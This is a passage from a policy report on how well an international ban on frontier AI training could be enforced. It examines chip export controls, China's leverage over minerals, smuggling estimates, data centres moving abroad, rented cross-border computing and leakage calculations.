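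Politics may restrict an embargo more than law does. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country. That May, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it. No other American policy has come as close to the embargo that a joint ban would need, and this one was abandoned within six months. It was also milder than an embargo, because it would have let many countries keep buying chips.

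Washington could put more pressure on other governments. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, under the November revision, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. Such threats might work on a small exporter. Using them against Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands would do more harm to American companies, which need the same suppliers for phones, cars and computers.

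### Controls that now point at China

The United States designed its current controls mainly to keep advanced chips from China. BIS (2026) says the November revision should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The new licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries has a similar aim, because BIS thought buyers there might pass chips on to prohibited users.

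A joint ban would have to redirect these controls from China to the countries that stayed out, possibly including American allies. China would be a partner, with its chips open to inspection. Current policy favours selling to those allies. The United States has an export programme to spread American AI technology abroad, and CNAS recommends "aggressively exporting AI chips to allies and democratic partners". Section 4 of the Senate bill would partly redirect the controls by barring chip exports to any country without comparable laws.

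American policy on chip sales to China has changed often. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

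BIS put that decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule covering chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials would now judge each application to export such chips separately, instead of presuming that they would refuse it. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IFP estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make itself that year.

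Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. By May, BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 chips, but official records listed them as not yet shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending on 25 October, which would be about 90,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

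The Chinese government caused part of the delay. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because the government has restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Those chips could support nearly four training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once. If the Chinese government can hold back that many chips from companies that want them, it could probably enforce much of an import ban. The American record is less reassuring for an embargo that might have to last for decades, since the US government changed its policy toward its main rival several times in two years.

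### China's hold on minerals

China makes few advanced chips for other countries, but it supplies materials that their industries need. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift newsletter, 2026). It has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use.

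China has already restricted mineral exports in disputes over chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restart China's shipments, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm.

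In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. The United States claims similar authority over some foreign products made with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. China suspended its measure the next month under a trade truce with Washington. It has extended that suspension until 10 January 2027, and a separate suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium runs until 27 January. China still requires export licences for the seven rare earths, so it can choose which foreign buyers to supply.

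In a joint ban, China could aim these restrictions at countries that refused to cooperate. They would be more useful as a threat than for blocking AI projects directly. A country can buy finished chips for a data centre without needing gallium, but its car makers and arms manufacturers need magnets. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would face pressure on their industries from both China and the United States, and could not easily turn to one for relief from the other.

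The threat might also become less effective with use. American officials already urge other governments to find suppliers outside China, and a long embargo would give those governments a stronger reason to do so. China suspended the measure so quickly that nobody has seen how well it could enforce its claim over foreign products.

### A small supplier that could grow

At current production levels, China's membership would add little to a chip embargo. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the end of the estimate's range most favourable to Huawei.

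Much of that output depends on foreign parts. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month, according to Epoch AI. About a third of the chips Huawei is making this year use memory from that stockpile or from smugglers, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Half use slower memory of a kind that Chinese factories can supply. A long public negotiation over an embargo would risk a similar buying rush by outside countries.

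With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire also argues that Huawei cannot catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, but Nvidia is also growing quickly.

However, if China did not join an embargo, the embargoed countries could still buy Chinese chips but not American-designed ones. What would matter then is how many chips China could sell them, not how that number compares with Nvidia's output. Huawei's 2026 production equals more than a quarter of the computing power that countries other than the United States and China had at the end of 2025. It would be enough for five training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

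China currently wants those chips for itself, so it would have few to spare, but it could make many more over time. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or four to six times the stock that the other countries had at the end of 2025. An American embargo that China didn't join would also give Huawei foreign customers with no other supplier, and their money could pay for new factories.

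Huawei's chips would be a poor substitute at first. Its best current chip has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and its software is much less mature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A foreign developer with less experience would probably struggle too. But more customers would help Huawei find and fix the faults, and it already links hundreds of chips together to make up for their individual weakness.

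If China joined a ban and stopped building data centres while its chip factories kept working, Huawei would have hundreds of thousands of chips a year that it could not sell at home. To keep them from going abroad, Beijing would have to forbid their export or close the production lines. China might also ask the United States to lift its controls on lithography machines and memory in return for joining. Lifting them would speed up the industry that now lags furthest behind and make China a much stronger competitor if the agreement collapsed. The MIRI draft guards against this by requiring both governments to consent before anyone sells chip-making equipment.

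### How many chips get through

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China, a large, rich country that badly wants them. This is the best available test of how an embargo might work.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

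Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted doubtful claims, then scaled up the total to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It assumed that outsiders learn of about a quarter of smuggling, but that the share could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles, and gave about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two estimates are close, but both methods rely on press reports and could miss the same hidden deals.

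Trade records support this. Epoch AI found a gap of about $3.2 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments, enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at MIRI's price. C4ADS, which traced diverted chips through public records, says its count almost certainly understates the problem because it covers only six months and only chips that appear in the documents.

Most of the chips in the reported cases passed through companies in third countries that claimed to be the final customer. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list, although courts have yet to test most of the claims. Catching a few large operations would stop much of the trade if that pattern is typical, but it may not be, because large schemes are easier to notice than small ones.

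The computing power smuggled each year tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. Newer chips pack more computing power into the same space, so smugglers can move more of it without moving many more boxes. The United States also banned exports of the H20 chip to China for part of 2025, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for illegal supplies.

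Despite this growth, the controls seem to have blocked most of what China would have bought. According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the amount smuggled in 2025 was less than a quarter of those orders. Orders are only a rough guide to demand, because companies often order more than they need when they expect a shortage. The controls have also kept SMIC from buying advanced lithography machines and closed most of the legal market for foreign HBM.

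The smuggled chips are still enough for very large projects. If someone gathered them in one place, 660,000 H100-equivalents could do four training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Even the low estimate would cover one such run, with 130,000 chips left over. If frontier runs have grown to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one run would need nearly all of the 660,000. The smuggled chips could do about 2,000 runs at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

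### Smuggling under a joint ban

Some of this smuggling would end if China joined. China is by far the largest market for smuggled AI chips, and Chinese law does not currently forbid their sale. A Chinese government that supported the ban could prosecute the dealers and inspect the data centres that buy from them. The remaining buyers would be in countries with smaller AI industries and usually less money.

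But a joint ban would give American officials many more countries to watch. They now worry mainly about chips reaching China and 21 other countries in the same restricted group. Under the ban, they would have to stop chips from reaching every country that had not joined, including some that buy them legally today.

Used chips could become a larger source of leaks than new ones. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, based on its share of the world total at the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of them were smuggled abroad, outside countries would gain about 120,000, three-quarters of the number needed to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Under a moratorium or training cap, owners could keep using their chips, so they would have little reason to sell them. A ban that closed existing data centres would leave owners with millions of idle chips, and some would be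 tempted to sell them to whoever paid most.

Countries that chips pass through would also have to help. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia has reasons to please the United States, and it set up a task force. But in November 2026, more than a year and a half after the request, the minister was still announcing new disclosure rules for data centres, as The Vanguard USA reports.

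If a joint embargo leaked as much as the controls on China did in 2025, outside countries would receive about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. They would otherwise have gained about 3.3 to 4.9 million in 2026, so smuggling would replace a tenth to a seventh of what they lost. The embargo would therefore cut their supply heavily and make leakage, measured by world compute, strongly negative. The smuggled chips would still be enough for three new projects a year at the 2025 frontier scale, if someone could gather them together. A coalition could accept that result if it wanted to slow most outside companies, but not if it feared a single dangerous project.

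### How long old chips stay useful

An embargo stops new chips from arriving but leaves outside countries with the chips they already have. MIRI expects these chips would wear out or become obsolete. Most owners replace AI chips after a few years, but many replace chips that still work because newer models do more calculations for the same electricity. Nvidia claims, for example, that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

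In the recent shortage, owners who couldn't get enough new chips have kept using old ones. According to IFP, Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that cloud companies had sold out of capacity on much of their six-year-old hardware, and Google said that even its eight-year-old chips were in full use. The price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although older chips usually get cheaper. Meta has said it will run some older data centres longer than planned because it can't buy enough new servers, according to CNAS.

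An embargo would make that shortage permanent for outside countries. Their companies would have no newer chips to switch to, and a government with a strategic reason to train a model would care little about the electricity bill. Technicians could also take parts from broken servers to repair others.

These examples show that some chips last eight years, but not how many fail before then. The table shows how a stock of 3.1 million H100-equivalents would shrink if a fixed share failed each year and none were replaced. The failure rates are assumptions. The numbers in brackets show how many runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP the surviving chips could do at once.

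| Share failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.8 million (11 runs) | 1.1 million (6 runs) |
| 20 per cent | 1.0 million (6 runs) | 330,000 (2 runs) |
| 30 per cent | 520,000 (3 runs) | 90,000 (less than 1 run) |

Even at the highest failure rate, the chips left after ten years could finish a run of that size in about five and a half months if they were all in one place, but most would still be scattered and in use for other work. However, an embargo that began at the end of 2026 would start with a stock at least twice as large. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, each doubling of the starting stock keeps a given number of chips running for about three years longer.

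## Data centres that move abroad and computing rented across borders

If a ban stopped a company from building a data centre at home, and there were no embargo on chips, the company could build in a country that still allowed it. It could also stay where it is and rent chips abroad over a network. Renting can take days and leaves little for an inspector to see, whereas a data centre abroad takes years to build and can't be hidden.

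### What decides where a blocked project goes

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They found that speed matters most. In the United States, a year's delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of what the data centre is worth over its life. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. Servers account for most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. The model relies mostly on public data, and the researchers call their conclusions tentative.

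They put the time from approval to the first working chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second for returns, after the Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

A moratorium would delay projects for an unknown length of time. If each further year of delay cost about the same, a three-year wait would cost an American project about $1.65 billion, or a sixth of its value. The delay from building in Germany, the slowest of the ten countries, would cost about half as much, not counting the more expensive electricity. A company that expected a long moratorium would therefore gain by moving even there. However, these estimates assume today's queues. If dozens of blocked American projects applied to the Finnish and Canadian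 grids at the same time, everyone would wait longer.

Some host countries are already limiting data centre construction. Malaysia's deputy prime minister told parliament in July that data centres would use a third of the country's energy by 2035, and the government said it would approve only projects with enough electricity and water, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026). In October a Finnish regulator ordered Google to halt work at two sites until it had completed environmental assessments, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*.

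Lenders and insurers also influence where data centres are built. Delays can force a developer to renegotiate its loans or lose them. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf costs $5 million for $100 million of cover, nineteen times what it cost before the war in Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the Emirates would drop from first place to sixth if a long war held up construction by a year.

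American export law currently makes it easier for American companies than for others to move data centres abroad, because they are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if the supplier reports its sales. Google can therefore equip a Malaysian campus more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exception for the Emirates is narrower and covers only entities that the US government has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

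Distance to users matters for some kinds of work, but a training run sends out almost nothing until it ends, so it can take place anywhere with enough chips and power. Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant quoted in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, thinks data centres for training are more likely to leave the United States than those that answer American users.

China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which sped up in 2022, encourages companies to build data centres away from users, in western provinces with cheap land and energy. Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes that many of these data centres run well below capacity, partly because chatbots and financial services need fast replies.

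But somebody who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay from using a distant data centre. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from California to Malaysia and back takes at least 0.14 seconds. Under a ban, companies could therefore serve many of their American users from abroad too, if the law let them.

### Bans inside the United States

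American towns, counties and states have already adopted hundreds of small moratoria on data centres. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis compared more than 300 of these moratoria with the records of individual projects. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in the affected areas, but the moratoria were likely to delay only three projects totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to come online nationwide in 2027.

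Most local moratoria only stop officials from accepting new applications, so projects with permits continue. Some expire before a developer needs approval. Others cover land where nobody plans to build. Michigan's 45 moratoria, for example, affect almost no planned capacity. The audit leaves out a pause in Texas, where the governor told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data centres. That pause could matter more, although the law firm Bracewell expects it to end in mid-December.

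A much larger figure circulated after the November elections. According to Sunnucks, Goldman Sachs said moratoria could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American data centres. CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* has the number in its headline, but the article says only that the bank expects 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity to open on schedule. The causes of delay it lists include power prices, equipment shortages, a lack of workers and government policy. The 45 per cent is probably the midpoint of the remaining 40 to 50 per cent, which would make it the share expected to be late for any reason.

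Goldman changed its forecast of American data centre capacity only slightly. In October it raised its estimate for the end of 2026 by 5 gigawatts, to 64, and cut its estimate for the end of 2027 by 5, to 90, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*.

The research firm Modo Energy tracks 633 gigawatts of proposed American AI data centres, and Kazanov says 26 per cent of that is in states whose new governors plan an immediate halt. The 633 gigawatts is seven times the total capacity that Goldman expects the country to have at the end of 2027, so developers will probably never build most of it, even if no governor orders a halt.

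A developer that loses one American site can usually look for another. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line, where it would still affect the same residents' air and water. Kazanov expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power plants before they go abroad. A national moratorium would rule out all of these, so the small effect of local bans is weak evidence of how much construction the Senate bill would push overseas.

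### Alphabet's Malaysian investment

On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Google's parent company Alphabet announced it would invest $15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. Sunnucks presents this as a sign that resistance at home is making developers look abroad.

Google's investment in Malaysia predates the American vote. The company announced a $2 billion project there in May 2024, according to the Russian-language article *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026). Its first campus was already operating when it announced the new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. On 2 November, the day before the vote, Google announced $160 million for a reservoir and water treatment plant to serve its planned site in Negeri Sembilan, Infobae reports. The reservoir, a clean-energy partnership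 with the national utility and a ceremony with the prime minister would all have taken time to arrange.

Alphabet may well have expected American politics to get harder, and that could have made the plan larger. But none of these accounts names an American project that the Malaysian campuses would replace. The plan's $7.5 billion a year is also only about 1 per cent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

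Companies also have reasons unrelated to a ban to build abroad. According to Sunnucks, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market flotation says it is looking at sites around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States.

Malaysia could become a large host of AI data centres. Oracle, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance are expanding there, and the announced capacity of planned data centres exceeds 6 gigawatts. If companies built all of it and used it only for AI chips, it could hold about 5.4 million H100-equivalents, assuming OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity. That is more than all countries except the United States and China had at the end of 2025.

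### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore shows what can happen when a country halts construction next to a willing neighbour. Data centres were straining the small island's electricity supply, and in 2019 the government stopped approving new ones. They used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but rationed new capacity. It awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators in July 2023. In May 2024, when Singapore had about 1,400 megawatts of data centre capacity, the government set out plans to add at least 300 more.

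Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had more land and power, and data centres there could still serve customers in Singapore quickly. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in Johor in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2024. Much of the 2024 figure was under construction or only planned, so working capacity grew far less.

Not all of this was leakage from Singapore. Johor's 1,600 megawatts exceeded everything Singapore had ever built, and a pause of about three years could hardly have blocked that much. The AI boom after 2022 raised demand in many countries. Chinese companies added to that demand because they could not buy the best American chips at home but could apparently rent them nearby, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

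Still, Johor went from almost nothing to a large construction programme in three years, and Singapore's pause helped it start. The move was easier than leaving the United States under the Senate bill would be, because developers only had to go a few dozen kilometres and no American embargo kept chips out of Malaysia.

### A comparison with carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country makes companies pay for carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that do not, and emissions rise there. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* They found that the rise in emissions abroad equalled 5 to 25 per cent of the cut at home, with an average of 14 per cent. When countries also charged for the carbon in imports, the average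 fell to 6 per cent.

Those studies simulated policies in economic models. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage from a real policy in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* They examined trade after the European Union began to charge factories for emissions, and found no evidence of leakage. The carbon price was low for much of that time and many factories got free permits, so they had little reason to leave.

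AI work might move abroad more readily under a ban than cement production does under a carbon charge. A cement company can pay the charge and stay, but an AI company that is banned from building must go elsewhere or give up. Cement is also expensive to ship, while an AI model can be sent abroad over the internet. And because a few rich companies own most of the chips, much of the industry could move if those companies decided to leave.

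Prices would also encourage relocation. In climate models, when one country burns less fuel, fuel gets cheaper for everyone else, who then burn more. In the same way, an American moratorium would free the chips meant for American data centres, and foreign buyers would get them sooner and perhaps for less. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, already warns that construction delays could leave AI companies with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms". Under a moratorium without an embargo, the present chip shortage would therefore do little to prevent relocation, because power and buildings would run short before chips did.

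With an embargo, AI could leak much less than carbon. Many countries sell coal and oil, but very few make advanced chips.

### Leakage with and without an export ban

The formula for the net cut, *s* × *d* × (1 − *L*), can show how much an export ban matters. The activity here is the AI compute that the world would install in a year. If a moratorium stops all of it in the covered countries, *d* is 1. The shares of new compute are those for early 2026: 78 per cent for the United States, about 10 for China and 12 for everyone else.

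Without an export ban, leakage depends on how fast outside countries can build. They might install two or four times as much compute as they otherwise would. With an export ban, they would have only Chinese and smuggled chips. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 3 per cent of the world's new compute, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would supply about 2 per cent. If the United States acted alone, outside countries, including China, would then install 5 per cent instead of 22. If China joined and stopped selling chips abroad, the remaining countries would install 2 per cent instead of 12.

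| Who stops building | Chips for outside countries | Leakage, *L* | Cut in the world's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No export ban, installations double | 0.28 | 56 per cent |
| United States | No export ban, installations quadruple | 0.85 | 12 per cent |
| United States | Export ban | −0.22 | 95 per cent |
| United States and China | No export ban, installations double | 0.14 | 76 per cent |
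| United States and China | No export ban, installations quadruple | 0.41 | 52 per cent |
| United States and China | Export ban | −0.11 | 98 per cent |

Doubling is a lot for one year. Under an American ban, it would require almost 6 million extra H100-equivalents, which would draw about 6.5 gigawatts, slightly more than all the capacity planned in Malaysia. Quadrupling would take about 20 extra gigawatts. Outside countries would probably need several years to reach that pace, so leakage would start low and rise.

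An export ban changes the result more than China's membership does. That finding depends on the generous assumptions that Taiwan and South Korea would refuse customers in every country outside the ban and that Huawei's output would stay small. But if the United States kept a ban in place alone for many years, Huawei would have the time and the customers to grow.

The percentages also apply only to new chips. At the recent growth rate, chips installed during the year would make up about 62 per cent of the world's stock at year-end. A 56 per cent cut in new compute would therefore leave the world with about a third less compute than without the cut.

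A training cap leaks differently, because developers could rent existing chips abroad instead of building data centres. Suppose three American developers each want to do a 90-day training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Together they would need about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter to a third of what countries other than the United States and China will probably have at the end of 2026. If the developers could outbid the present users, and the cap didn't stop them from renting, all three runs would go ahead. Leakage would be 1 and the net cut zero, whether or not China had joined. An export ban would not help, because the chips would already be abroad.

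### How to train on chips in another country

A developer can use foreign chips without sending anyone to see them. The steps are simple:

1. A company in, say, Malaysia lawfully buys servers and installs them in its data centre.
2. A developer in another country signs a contract to use some of them for several months.
3. The developer's engineers copy their code and training data to the servers. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, takes up about 60 terabytes. It would take around 13 hours to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.
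4. The engineers start the run from their own desks and watch its progress. The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the data centre.
5. They download the finished parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, fills one terabyte and takes about 13 minutes to download.

No chip crosses a border after the first step. Inspectors in the developer's country would find an office with ordinary computers, and a law that limits only the use of chips within that country would not apply. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says that American export law has traditionally had the same gap and that the cloud industry has relied on it for nearly twenty years.

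Renting affects a moratorium less directly than it affects a cap. When an American developer rents existing chips in Malaysia, somebody else loses the use of them, and the world has no more compute than before. Over time, though, the rent pays for new data centres in Malaysia.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Chinese developers have rented computing abroad to get around American controls. The Wall Street Journal found that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the Indonesian operator bought the chips, 32 racks of GB200s, only after it had found the Chinese customer.

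Those 32 racks have the computing power of about 5,200 H100s. In 90 days they could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times MIRI's ceiling. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in South-East Asia too. The US government has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

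Sales records are only weak evidence of the scale of the trade. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after American controls began, but a billing address does not show where the chips went or who used them.

Some of the chips that Chinese companies have rented were in the United States. According to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, reports in 2024 revealed that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services since at least 2023.

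### American law on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

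BIS went ahead without it. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 758 H100s, or five GB200 racks, exceed the limit. INF Tech's 32 racks would be about seven times the limit.

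BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several sites. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If their owner begins to rent them out in a way that the rule restricts, it must get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already rent out chips in this way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

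The limit suits slowing China's largest developers, but it would be too loose for a cap as low as MIRI's. With 757 H100s, just under the limit, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, so the rule itself does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there, as ByteDance did.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Under a joint ban, the Chinese government would need similar rules for its own companies' foreign data centres.

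Rules on rented computing work only if someone knows who is renting it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large AI models with potential for malicious use. The November rule requires chip sellers to find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use.

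Nvidia now refuses to sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. BIS uses the same threshold to decide when to treat a foreign customer as a data centre's main user. A very large data centre could still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese companies without exceeding it.

Checking owners is difficult because a developer can rent through a company with no obvious connection to it. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule tries to address this by covering customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company. The data centre would have to find out what its customer does with the finished model, possibly months after someone else has started using the chips.

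### Where the chips are, who owns them and who is training

A government can apply a ban to chips on its territory, to chips its companies own, or to developers under its authority, and this choice determines which training runs the ban would not cover.

A rule based on where the chips are is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit the building. It also applies to foreigners who rent computing there. But it leaves a company free to train in any country that hasn't joined, which makes it a weak basis for a training cap.

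A rule based on ownership would cover American cloud companies' data centres in Malaysia or Finland. The United States wrote such a rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but later abandoned it. It would have let the most trusted companies build data centres abroad without separate licences if they kept at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). They could have placed no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. But a company could avoid an ownership rule by selling its foreign data centres to a local partner and renting them back.

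A rule based on who is training a model would instead apply wherever the developer trains it. American guidance from May 2025 was a step towards such a rule. Under it, foreign companies could face trade restrictions for training certain models on behalf of Chinese companies. The guidance applied only to models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. This kind of rule covers American and Chinese developers that rent computing abroad, but not a French developer. It also depends on knowing who is behind each training run.

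The table applies each rule to five possible training runs under a ban by the United States and China.

| Training run | Rule on location | Rule on ownership | Rule on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, American-owned chips in Malaysia | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| American developer, Malaysian-owned chips in Malaysia | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| French developer, American-owned chips in Malaysia | Missed | Covered | Missed |
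| French developer, French-owned chips in the United States | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| French developer, French-owned chips in France | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A ban that used all three rules would still not cover the last run. American export law might apply to it because of where the chips come from, since the US government already claims authority under the November rule over how foreign owners use American chips after they arrive. BIS could try to add a condition against using them for training above a cap. But its authority over computing services is already in doubt, and WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had lobbied for a new law.

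The government would also need a penalty that worked abroad. The Vanguard USA reports that operators that ignore the present rule risk losing future shipments of American chips. That is a serious threat to a growing data centre, but it would not work under a full embargo, because the operator would get no more chips whether it obeyed or not.

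## How far AI can advance on less computing power

A developer outside the ban that can get no more chips can still build better models, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. The faster they do so, the sooner the leaders would lose their advantage in compute after a halt. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute needs about two years to catch up. If it falls by a factor of sixty, the developer needs about seven months. Published estimates cover that whole range, and all of them come from years when American and Chinese companies were advancing rapidly.

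### Improvement without a larger training run

The most familiar way to advance AI with less computing power is to improve the methods. A new model design that cuts the compute needed to a third helps a developer about as much as tripling its chips.

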